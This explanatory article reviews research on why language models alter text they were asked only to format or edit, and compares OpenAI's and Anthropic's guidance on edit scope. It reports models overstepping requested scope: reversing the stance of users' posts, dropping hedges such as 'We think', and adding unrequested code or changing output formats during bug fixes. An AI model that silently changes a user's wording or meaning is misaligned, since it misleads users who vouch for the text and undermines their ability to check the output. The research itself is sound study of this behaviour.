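Tsirtsis and colleagues combined five automatic classifiers to judge whether a post was for or against its topic. They used only posts whose stance the combined classifiers had identified correctly, then counted how often the edited version took the opposite stance. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

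| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

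Gemma's reversals mostly ran in one direction. It turned anti-feminist posts into feminist ones 60.8% of the time and did the opposite 0.4% of the time. On atheism, it tended to reverse posts in favour. GPT-5.6 Luna did much better on nearly every measure, but still reversed roughly one in five anti-feminist posts and one in seven posts sceptical of climate change.

Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors. The classifiers misjudged about 18% of human-written posts on feminism, their worst topic. Similar mistakes on the edited posts could account for a good part of Luna's 18.8%, but they would have to be almost entirely in one direction, because Luna's rate in the other direction was only 0.9%. Classifier errors could not plausibly produce Gemma's 60.8%.

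Some of the printed examples reverse the user's view so clearly that no classifier is needed to detect it. One user wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, took the sarcasm literally, warned that "our climate's under pressure" and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. Another user wrote that Jesus "wasn't real". In Gemma's version, his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today".

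The instructions made the task unnecessarily hard. They asked for two or three sentences, so a model often had to add material to a one-line post, and they asked for "more engaging" text, which invites a change of tone. Many of the original posts were also sarcastic or hostile, and softening an insult can easily remove the opinion that came with it. None of this applies to a request for paragraph breaks. The rates are best read as a warning that a model asked to improve a text may change its meaning even when the same prompt tells it not to.

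Tsirtsis and colleagues also had the models draft posts from one-sentence arguments, which gives them even more freedom than editing does. Luna did worse on some topics in this task. It reversed 18.6% of the arguments against abortion, compared with 5.6% of the posts against abortion in the editing task. The two tasks used different source texts, so the extra freedom may not be the only reason for the difference.

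Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversed posts out of their main analysis because a user would probably notice a reversal before publishing. They found that the models also shifted opinions in posts that stayed on the same side. Gemma 3 12B shifted opinions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them the other way.

These shifts are easier to miss. One feminist wrote, with some irony, that "I guess" trying to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B kept the writer's position but removed the irony and the "I guess". Its version began "I'm proud to stand up" and ended by calling the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The classifiers' score for support of feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97 out of 1.

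## Why do models rewrite text that they could copy?

When a user asks for formatting, the model has the original text and could copy every word. There is some evidence for four explanations of why it sometimes doesn't: copying may be less reliable than it looks, models may carry over the meaning of a phrase without its wording, training may reward polished text, and the request may not rule out changes. All four could be true at once, and nobody appears to have tested them against each other on a formatting request.

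### Copying is a prediction

When a model regenerates a whole document, it can make an error at any token, including those it should leave unchanged. The table extends the earlier illustrative calculation, which assumes independent errors, to longer texts and more reliable copying.

| Chance of copying each token correctly | 1,000 tokens intact | 5,000 tokens intact |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% |
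| 99.99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 95% |

Even if a model copied 99.99% of tokens correctly, nearly four in ten texts of 5,000 tokens would contain an error. The models that added paragraph breaks to TED talks were probably slightly more accurate. If a typical talk is about 2,500 tokens long, their failure rates of 9% to 17% imply that they copied more than 99.99% of tokens correctly.

However, real errors are not independent. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models lists of long decimal numbers to copy into Python code. With 100 numbers, 41% of runs were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers was.

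The average share of numbers copied also fell, from 63% to 16% to 7%. If each number had the same independent chance of being copied, that share would have stayed the same as the lists grew. A limit on output length may explain some of the fall, because the best runs with 500 numbers all stopped at around 270. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained none of them, which means many models did not do the task at all, rather than making small mistakes.

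*When Copying Is Hard* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, usually scored the correct token far above the best alternative. Errors clustered in the few places where the two scores were nearly equal. A document's risk of errors therefore depends on how many of these near-ties it contains, and can be much lower or higher than the average error rate suggests.

In one case, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". In another, it was copying a laboratory procedure and stopped after the first sentence, apparently because the full stop looked like the end of the passage. The missing sentence described what the researchers had done with the control cells.

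Random sampling does not seem to be the main cause. When Qwen3-8B picked tokens with moderate randomness, its exact-match rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its rate when it always took the most probable token.

Formatting could create near-ties that plain copying would not. In the patient example, "We" follows a full stop in the original, where it is an ordinary choice. In the list, it follows a bullet symbol, and bullets often begin with a noun or a number, so "14" becomes a more likely alternative. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing the two words' scores with and without the bullet.

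### Losing the place

Newer and larger models have trouble copying repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings made of two symbols and on a task close to a formatting request, turning 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%.

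Wen and colleagues think the models find their place partly by matching the surrounding text. To copy the word after "14 of the 20", a model can search the original for that phrase and take the next word. This works if the phrase occurs once. If it occurs five times, the model may continue from the wrong occurrence and skip or repeat the text between it and the right one.

Counting positions would avoid the problem, but it is harder to learn because the distance back to the right word depends on the length of the text. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model can copy by position, but the small models they trained to copy learned a mixture of counting and matching.

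They then gave each token a row and column number, starting a new row at every line break, so that a word and its copy shared a column. Copying improved greatly, which supports their explanation. This numbering might help less with formatting, though, because adding line breaks would put copied words in different columns from the originals.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that copy random strings accurately. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third.

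Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings, and ordinary prose is far less repetitive. Contracts do reuse stock phrases, which may be one reason they were the hardest texts in *When Copying Is Hard*. But the models in that test also had to find the right clauses and put them into a data format called JSON, so repetition may explain little of the difficulty.

There is strong evidence that models make copying errors, which could easily explain a missing paragraph or a wrong digit. Such errors don't explain synonyms and smoother phrasing as well. Accidental errors would probably be less consistent than GPT-4o's changes to the Persian sentences, which tended to make them tidier and more formal.

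### Copying the meaning without the words

A model can also keep the meaning of a passage but lose its wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that language models copy in two ways. Both use attention heads, components that retrieve information from earlier tokens.

A token induction head copies one token at a time. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the head finds that earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. A concept induction head copies the meaning of a whole word that spans several tokens, using information it retrieves from the end of that word.

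Feucht and colleagues found the concept heads with a technique called patching, which moves part of a model's internal activity from one run to another. It went as follows:

1. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which it reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random tokens and added "w", so that the model could predict "ax" by copying.
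2. They made a second prompt with different random tokens in the first half and no "waxwing", which left nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output from the first run, just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same point in the second run.
4. They measured how much the probability of "ax" rose.

At the point where they inserted the output, the next token is "w", followed by "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely must therefore carry information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The top heads on the two lists barely overlapped.

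They then disabled groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average output over unrelated text. Llama-2-7b did much worse at translating words and finding synonyms without its top concept heads, but it could still copy. Disabling its top token heads instead left it unable to copy nonsense, though it could still copy lists of English words and translate them.

Whole sentences were easier to disrupt. Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, which it had copied perfectly before. The model dropped the aside "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. When they did the same to Llama-3-8b, a larger related model, it rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

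These changes look much like the unrequested changes in edited documents. The preposition became more conventional, the word order changed but stayed grammatical, and a qualifying phrase disappeared, as "We think" did in the patient example.

Another experiment suggests why the wording is lost. Feucht and colleagues took the output of the concept heads while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian. When they inserted that output while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. The concept heads had carried the meaning without the language, so a model that depends on them has to generate the wording again.

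These results show a possible mechanism, but not that it causes rewriting in deployed assistants. Feucht and colleagues disabled the models' token heads, which does not happen when someone asks an assistant for bullet points. They also chose to disable 32 because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, and their results for one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear. To link the mechanism to real edits, researchers would need to record both kinds of head while an assistant formats a document and check whether the token heads have less influence at the words that change.

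### A separate component for copying

A standard language model produces copied and new words through the same final layer, which scores the whole vocabulary. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) argue that this layer makes copying hard to learn. During training, corrections to the model's predictions pass back through the layer, and in their measurements over 99% of that signal was lost. They made copying a separate part of their model.

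Their design adds a component that points at an earlier place in the text and proposes the token found there. The model then combines the two predictions for each possible next token *v*:

P(*v*) = (1 − λ) × P_vocabulary(*v*) + λ × P_copy(*v*)

P_vocabulary is the ordinary prediction. P_copy is the sum of the probabilities that the new component gives to earlier positions containing *v*. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model relies on copying at that step.

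Suppose the ordinary prediction gives "We" a probability of 0.3 after the bullet symbol, and the copying component gives it 0.95. With λ at 0.9, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.89. With λ at 0.1, it is about 0.37.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the new component. In one test, the models had to predict the second half of a random sequence, which repeated the first half. The largest copy-paste model with ordinary attention was almost perfect at every length. Its standard counterpart got worse as the distance between repeated tokens grew, and it did worse than random guessing when the repeated sequence was 1,024 tokens long. On short sequences, the standard models used 13 to 15 induction heads, while the copy-paste models used only four.

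This is good evidence that the standard design makes copying harder than it needs to be, at least in small models. Godey and Artzi did not test editing, and commercial assistants are much larger than the models they trained.

The component might not keep a user's wording either. The model learns λ from its training, so training that favoured rewording could lower λ wherever a different word seemed better.

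### Does training reward polish?

After learning to predict text, most assistants are trained further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people usually choose the more polished of two edits, an assistant could learn to polish text whether or not the user asked for it.

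Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) found such a preference in *Seeing Like an AI*. They gave GPT-4 Wikipedia's rules on neutral language and 200 passages that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased, and asked it to make the passages neutral. They then compared its versions with the editors' corrections.

GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. Excluding very common words from the count, GPT-4 made about 14 changes per passage and the editors made about four. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted.

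In a passage about a language spoken in Java, an editor changed only the word "Unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also replaced the claim that residents think the language is out of date with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". In another passage, the problem was the word "noted" before a photographer's name. GPT-4 described him as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and no more neutral.

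An instruction to edit only what was necessary helped somewhat. When GPT-4 rewrote the passages directly, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%. But it also missed more of the necessary changes, making 67% of the editors' removals, down from 77%.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed pairs of corrections to 147 people recruited online, without telling them which came from GPT-4. The participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They judged that its direct rewrites added unnecessary information 27% of the time, compared with 28% for the editors' corrections. The extra changes seemed to bother these readers little, and probably made the text more appealing to them.

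Some of the extra changes were improvements. The original said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. The editor strengthened this to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions changed it to "claims to treat", which attributes the claim to the clinic.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may explain why people liked GPT-4's versions, but they did not test this. Their raters judged neutrality and fluency, not whether a correction stayed within scope, and none of their judgements were used to train GPT-4. If a company did train a model on such judgements, they would push it toward writing versions like GPT-4's.

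Another, simpler explanation is that models first learn to predict text from huge collections that include a lot of edited prose, so polished wording may already be the most probable. A model could therefore smooth out a clumsy sentence even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

### What reward models favour

Research on reward models gives this explanation some support, though findings on length conflict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes biases towards longer answers, jargon, and bullet points even where prose would suit the content better. It suggests that lists may be overrepresented among the answers people preferred in the training data.

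Some newer reward models are biased against long answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wordy and concise versions of correct answers. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions, but several recent ones, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, penalised them. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

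A preference for length would explain the patient example poorly, because the faulty list has 14 words and the original has 19. A preference for confident language would fit better. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for this bias, among others, and defines it as favouring assertive wording even when the confidence is unrelated to correctness. A reward model with that bias would tend to score "14 of 20 patients showed improvement" above "We think 14 of the 20 patients improved". Nobody seems to have run this comparison on edited text.

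*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that rewards affect the size of edits. One model was rewarded for individual edits to heated arguments. Its edits stayed close to the original, and 95% of those to arguments with toxic emotions passed a similarity check. A model trained with a different reward and a different algorithm made fewer but larger rewrites, and only 48% passed. The reward and the algorithm could each have contributed to the gap, but it shows that training can greatly change how much a model rewrites on the same kind of task.

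The way researchers score edits could have a similar effect. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) proposes to evaluate grammar correction by its result rather than by the number of edits. This makes sense if the user mainly wants good prose. But if developers trained a model only on the quality of the finished sentence, the score would not discourage it from rewording a sentence that was already acceptable.

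Preference training plausibly makes assistants rewrite more, and the Persian punctuation results also suggest this. But the reward-model studies mostly concern answers to questions, and none shows that an assistant began changing words in formatting tasks because of its reward.

### Unclear requests and editing habits

Some rewriting may come from the request itself. A person who pastes in rough notes and writes "format this nicely" could want line breaks or a finished document, and the model has to guess which. The verb can also matter a lot. Models changed the student essays far more when Abdulhai and colleagues asked them to "rewrite" the text than when they asked for a grammar revision.

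Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, though. The prompts for paragraph breaks and for Persian punctuation both included an instruction to keep the words, but the model still changed some of them.

The phrasing of even a clear request can affect the result. *When Copying Is Hard* tested three wordings of the same instruction to copy a passage from a scientific article. Qwen3-8B copied the passage exactly 77% of the time with the original wording, 78% with one alternative and 56% with another. The wording that did worst on articles did best on code. Since all three wordings asked for an exact copy, a misunderstanding about scope is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap.

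Models may also learn to rewrite from examples of editing. A typical example pairs a rough text with a better one, and a model that sees many of them may learn to treat pasted text as something to improve. Haque and colleagues suggest a related cause, which they did not test. Training models to be helpful and concise may encourage them to summarise or restructure material they should reproduce.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, three small models trained on between 658 and 2,250 examples of exact copying for each type of text, and their average exact-match rate rose from 52% to 91%. This is some indirect evidence that the models already had much of the ability they needed, because so few examples would hardly be enough to teach copying from nothing.

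The examples also taught them where each passage should end and how to lay out the answer, so the improvement does not show how much of the problem was a habit of rewriting. Training only raised Qwen3-4B from 54% to 56% on random strings, and Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still failed on repetitive strings after they trained it to copy. For some texts, the problem is probably a lack of ability rather than a habit.

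### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers could separate these causes by giving models the same texts and changing one condition at a time. Each text would have two versions of equal length, one well edited and one clumsy but correct. Researchers would ask the model to copy the text exactly, to add paragraph breaks while keeping every word, or simply to "format this".

Researchers would repeat this test on one model after it had learned to predict text, after it had seen example answers, and after preference training. The earliest version of the model would need a few worked examples in its prompt because it would not follow instructions reliably. Editors who did not know which text was the original would then judge whether each change improved or worsened it.

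| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Copying errors | Words change even when the task is only to copy, more often in long or repetitive texts, and the changes rarely improve them |
| Copying by meaning | Most changes are synonyms or new word orders, and strengthening the token heads reduces them |
| Polished text being more probable | Clumsy sentences change more than well-edited ones before the model has seen any example answers |
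| Habits from examples of editing | Changes increase after training on example answers |
| Training that rewards polish | Changes increase again after preference training, mostly in clumsy sentences |
| Unclear requests | Changes mostly disappear when the user asks to keep every word |

Comparing the plain copying task with the paragraph task would also show whether formatting adds errors, as the guess about bullet symbols predicts. OLMo 2, one of the model families that Feucht and colleagues studied, has public versions from each stage of training, so an outside group could run the experiment without a company's help. The results might not apply to the largest commercial assistants, whose earlier versions are not public.

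## How literally should an assistant take a request to format?

When a request is unclear, the assistant has to decide how much the user wants changed. Even a clear request may not settle every question. For example, someone who asks for bullet points has not said whether to correct a misspelt word.

An assistant can keep to strict scope, changing only what the user asked it to change, or take latitude and also make changes the user would probably want. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, which they also use in training. OpenAI's document comes close to strict scope for formatting, while Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement.

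### OpenAI's rule

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule called "Avoid overstepping" for tasks where the assistant transforms a text, such as translating it, annotating it or changing its formatting (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, the assistant should not change any aspect of the text it wasn't asked to change. In a chat, it may tell the user that the text needs other changes.

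Both of OpenAI's examples for this rule use the same Python function, which should find the smallest number in a list. It starts with a minimum of 0 and replaces it only when it finds a smaller number, so it wrongly returns 0 for a list of positive numbers. The user asks the assistant only to add type labels, which state what kind of value each variable holds.

In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant adds the labels and leaves the bug in place. In a chat, it then describes the bug and suggests a fix. If a developer has asked for only the code, it doesn't mention the bug, because other software may be reading the output. OpenAI counts fixing the bug without saying so as a violation.

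The model answer seems to go slightly too far. The assistant also changes the starting value from 0 to 0.0, which OpenAI says is necessary for the labels to be sound. But Python's typing rules accept a whole number where a label specifies a decimal, so the labels would have been valid anyway. The edited function returns 0.0 instead of 0 for a list of positive numbers, and a program that printed the result would show the difference. Hardly anyone would mind, and in the chat version the assistant reports the change. Still, an unneeded edit in OpenAI's own example of restraint suggests that deciding which edits a request allows is harder than it looks.

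OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of rules that nobody can override from a larger set of defaults. The rule on overstepping is a default, so a user can ask for more editing, but has to do so explicitly. Hints in the context can override only weaker defaults, called guidelines. A messy draft is a hint, so by itself it would not permit the assistant to reword anything.

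However, under the same rule, the assistant should also address "implied intent" within reason, and under a stronger rule it should consider an instruction's purpose as well as its literal wording. Somebody who writes "format this nicely" above a page of rough notes may be implying that the sentences need tidying too. Both examples concern code and a precise request, so they don't help much with this case.

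OpenAI already told models to be helpful "without overstepping" in the first draft of the Model Spec, which it announced in *Introducing the Model Spec*. It has revised the document since October 2025, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule. The August revision also included some small changes that the summary does not list.

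OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The gap between those two models was almost 30 points in the part of the Model Spec that contains the rule on overstepping.

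That is encouraging, but the same part also covers factual accuracy and creativity, and Guo and Wolfe give no figure for overstepping alone. The 596 conversations tested 225 clauses, on average fewer than three conversations per clause.

### Anthropic's appeal to judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering one could be too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

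Formatting is a narrower job than improving flow, so the second example presumably also rules out substantive edits when a user asks only for formatting. It doesn't settle whether the assistant may make smaller changes, such as correcting a spelling or replacing a clumsy word.

The constitution's advice on code is a little looser than OpenAI's. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but "not necessarily" fix them, so it may sometimes be right to fix them. But the tasks differ, since a user who asks for a bug fix wants the program to work, while a user who asks for type labels may not be thinking about bugs at all.

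Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, although rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate the assistant if it had no firm commitment.

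Formatting seems to suit a rule because assistants may misjudge what the user wants. GPT-4o replaced informal Persian words with formal ones when asked only to add punctuation, which suggests this kind of poor judgement. "Keep every word" is also unusually easy to check, because software can compare two lists of words instantly but can't easily determine whether an edit was "too liberal".

Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour much more widely. Their example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this does not help the person. It might start to act as though protecting itself mattered more than meeting people's needs. Similarly, a model trained never to correct a typo might become unhelpfully literal in other tasks. Explaining the reason for the rule, as Anthropic tries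 to do with the rules it keeps, might reduce that risk.

### Suggesting a change without making it

English Wikipedia's 2026 guideline allows editors to use language models to suggest copyedits to their own writing, but warns that the models "can go beyond what you ask". Editors remain responsible for the changes they accept, which matters because a sentence on Wikipedia usually depends on a cited source, and a smoother version may no longer match that source.

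This is much like the Australian rule that proofreaders query problems instead of changing the content. A proofreader may spell better than the author but still lack the authority to change the text.

### The case for strict scope

The argument from authorship is that people who put their names to a text vouch for its wording. In the patient-trial example, the researchers use "We think" to show how sure they are, which only they know. An assistant that removes the phrase makes a stronger claim on their behalf. It also can't tell from the text which awkward phrases are deliberate, and a lawyer may have spent a week negotiating one of them.

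Users also have to answer for changes they did not make. Anthropic's lawyer, for example, had to explain Claude's citation errors to a federal court. The same problem arises when other people have already approved a text. A reworded consent form is no longer the one an ethics committee approved, even if patients would find it clearer.

Predictability matters most when someone formats many documents at once. A person with 200 reports can't reread them all, but if the assistant may not change any words, software can compare each output with its original and flag every difference in wording. If the assistant may also correct obvious errors, the software has to allow some changes, and a simple limit on edit distance can't distinguish a corrected typo from a deleted "but".

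OpenAI gives similar guidance for agents that carry out longer tasks. The agent and the user should agree on a scope, and the agent should stay within it even when going further seems best for the user. If a wider scope would give much better results, the agent should tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI had tasks such as booking a trip in mind, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that edits a file directly, since the user may send the file on without rereading it.

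### The case for latitude

People leave a lot out of their requests. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an error message without a question and hopes for an explanation. Someone who asks for bullet points probably hasn't noticed a typo in the text, or they would have fixed it. A human assistant who retyped a report and kept the misspelling "pateints" would look careless, or possibly resentful.

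Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect standards that users don't state and might not mention even if asked about their goals. They give the example of a user who probably doesn't want the assistant to switch to another programming language. Correct spelling seems to be another such standard.

Taking "format" literally also favours people who are good at writing prompts. A person working in a second language might say "format" and mean "make this presentable". If the assistant adds only line breaks, that person may not know what else to ask for. Askell and colleagues argue that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and usually has drawbacks, even when it is justified.

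These are good reasons to correct an obvious misspelling, but much weaker reasons to reword a sentence. The assistant can be less confident that the user wants a sentence reworded, and rewording does more harm if the user doesn't want it.

Suppose a silent correction saves ten seconds when the user wants it. When the user doesn't want it, finding and repairing it takes ten minutes. If *p* is the chance that the user wants the correction, making it saves time on average only if:

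10 × *p* > 600 × (1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be above about 98.4%. Changing "pateints" to "patients" would surely meet that threshold, but changing "dropped out" to "withdrew" would not, because many people would rather keep their own words. The times are invented, and the threshold would be lower if unwanted changes wasted less time. If an unwanted change wasted only the ten seconds that a wanted one saved, the assistant would need to be right just over half the time.

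### Can models guess which edits people want?

The case for latitude assumes that assistants can guess fairly well what users want. Kikuta tested a similar ability by asking models to predict a user's next edit request. The test set contained 1,136 real conversations with ChatGPT models from January to July 2025. In each, the assistant produced something such as code, a document or an email, and the user then asked for a change.

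Each model read the conversation up to the user's request and made five guesses at that request, with the most likely first. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, split the actual request into separate requirements and accepted a guess only if it covered all of them. A person checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with 93.

For comparison, Kikuta also tried five stock requests, such as making the text shorter or fixing the errors in the code. The last two columns below divide the requests into those that a model could infer from the conversation and those that introduced new information.

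| Source of guesses | First guess correct | One of five correct | One of five, no new information | One of five, new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28% | 47% | 57% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14% | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| Popular stock requests | 6% | 17% | 20% | 9% |

An assistant that edits without asking normally returns one version, so its first guess matters most. GPT-6.1 Sol's first guess was correct 28% of the time, below even the 50% threshold. Its five guesses included a correct one for 66% of the requests with a single requirement, but for only 13% of those with three or more.

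Some requests were almost impossible to predict. After the assistant polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the session could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not come up earlier in the conversation.

Kikuta then trained a second model to filter out lists of guesses that weren't good enough to show. At one setting, it showed GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions 72% less often, and the share of displayed lists with a correct guess among the five rose from 47% to 62%. This is a useful improvement for a list of suggestions, but more than a third of the displayed lists still lacked a correct guess.

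These figures probably overstate how well the models would do as silent editors, for two reasons. Every conversation in the test led to an edit request, so the models never had to recognise that a user was happy with the text. The test also allowed guesses to include extra details that did not conflict with the request, and in a silent edit those details could become unrequested changes.

But a wrong guess in this test isn't necessarily an unwelcome edit. The user who wanted to mention the Monday meeting might also have been glad to see a typo corrected. The test also used text that an assistant had written, which probably contains few spelling mistakes. The results are therefore a good reason not to let assistants shorten, expand or restyle a text on a guess, but they are very little evidence about whether assistants should correct a typo such as "pateints".

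Kikuta proposed showing the guesses as suggestions that users could click. This is much safer than applying them as edits, because users can dismiss a wrong suggestion at a glance but may not notice a wrong edit. Too many bad suggestions could still annoy users, and Kikuta did not test how they responded.

### Formatting the text and reporting errors

An assistant can follow a strict rule about the text and still be helpful about its mistakes. Suppose the researcher's second sentence reads "We think 14 of the 20 pateints improved, but two dropped out early." The assistant could return:

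> - The trial ran for six weeks.
> - We think 14 of the 20 pateints improved, but two dropped out early.
>
> I kept your wording. "Pateints" in the second bullet looks like a misspelling of "patients". Would you like me to correct it?

The researcher can fix the word in a few seconds, and software can still confirm that the list contains all the original words in order. OpenAI's rule also allows this in a chat, and Anthropic's advice about bugs is similar.

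Correcting the misspelling and reporting the correction would save the researcher a step. Many users would prefer this for such an obvious error, and it would do little harm. But the assistant would report only the changes it meant to make. If it had also dropped "We think" through a copying error, its note might not mention the omission, and the researcher might reasonably assume that "patients" was the only change.

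Other misspellings are harder to correct safely. If the first sentence said that the trial ran for "sixt weeks", the researcher could have meant six, sixteen or sixty. "Six" and "sixty" are each one letter away, so the spelling doesn't show which number was meant. An assistant that silently picked one would replace a visible mistake with a plausible number that readers would have little reason to check. Unusual spellings can also be correct, as in surnames, company names and quotations from other people's writing.

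Reporting errors separately also has drawbacks. A user in a hurry may copy the list, ignore the note and send out the typo. In a long document, a separate question about each error would be tiresome, and OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation can train people to approve everything automatically. One short note at the end would be better. In it, the assistant could list the errors that might affect the meaning, give the number of simple misspellings and offer to correct those together. Users who always want their spelling corrected could say so once, which would make the corrections part of the request.

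The approach is harder to use when no person reads the reply. OpenAI tells the assistant not to comment if a developer has asked for only the transformed text, because a note about spelling could end up on a web page. The error then stays in the text unreported. Developers can avoid this by asking for the formatted text and possible errors in separate fields, so that their software can publish the first and send the second to an editor.

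## Do instructions and training make models edit less?

Instructions and training both usually reduce unnecessary edits, but neither eliminates them. The best evidence comes from code repair, because researchers can plant a bug and know exactly how small the correct edit is. The evidence on prose is weaker, and nobody appears to have compared assistants with and without such instructions or training on formatting-only requests.

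### Bugs with a known repair

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with tests. They added one or two small bugs to each function, for example by changing "<" to "<=", and checked that the function then failed its tests. The minimal edit was to undo the bugs. Half of these repairs changed a single name, number or symbol, and none affected more than two lines.

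They then measured how much further each model went than it needed to:

excess = *d*(model's version, broken code) − *d*(known repair, broken code)

Here *d* is the edit distance, counted in names, numbers and symbols, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than the known repair did. In a function with 110 of these elements, which is about average, a model that made 23 changes where one was enough would have an excess of 22/110, or 0.20. Zhu and colleagues calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model could not score well by leaving the bug in place.

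One function had an error in a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types, handled invalid values and resampled a curve. Both its version and the one-line fix passed the function's five tests. Among the models that passed these tests every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and in nearly every pair, most of them found the repair with the lower excess easier to review and more faithful to the original. A high excess doesn't always mean over-editing, though. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

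The most common unnecessary edits were extra safety checks and complete rewrites of how the function worked. About a third of the most heavily edited repairs changed what the function returned or did. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a file that had one record per line with a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but a program that read the file line by line could have stopped working.

### One extra clause

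Zhu and colleagues compared two prompts across 50 settings, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two settings. The plain prompt ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the average result and the results for five of the models with reasoning.

| Model | Excess, plain prompt | Excess, added clause | Tests passed, plain prompt | Tests passed, added clause |
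|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Average of all 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The ten-word clause reduced the excess in every setting, by a third on average, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The improvement was generally largest in the models that had rewritten the most.

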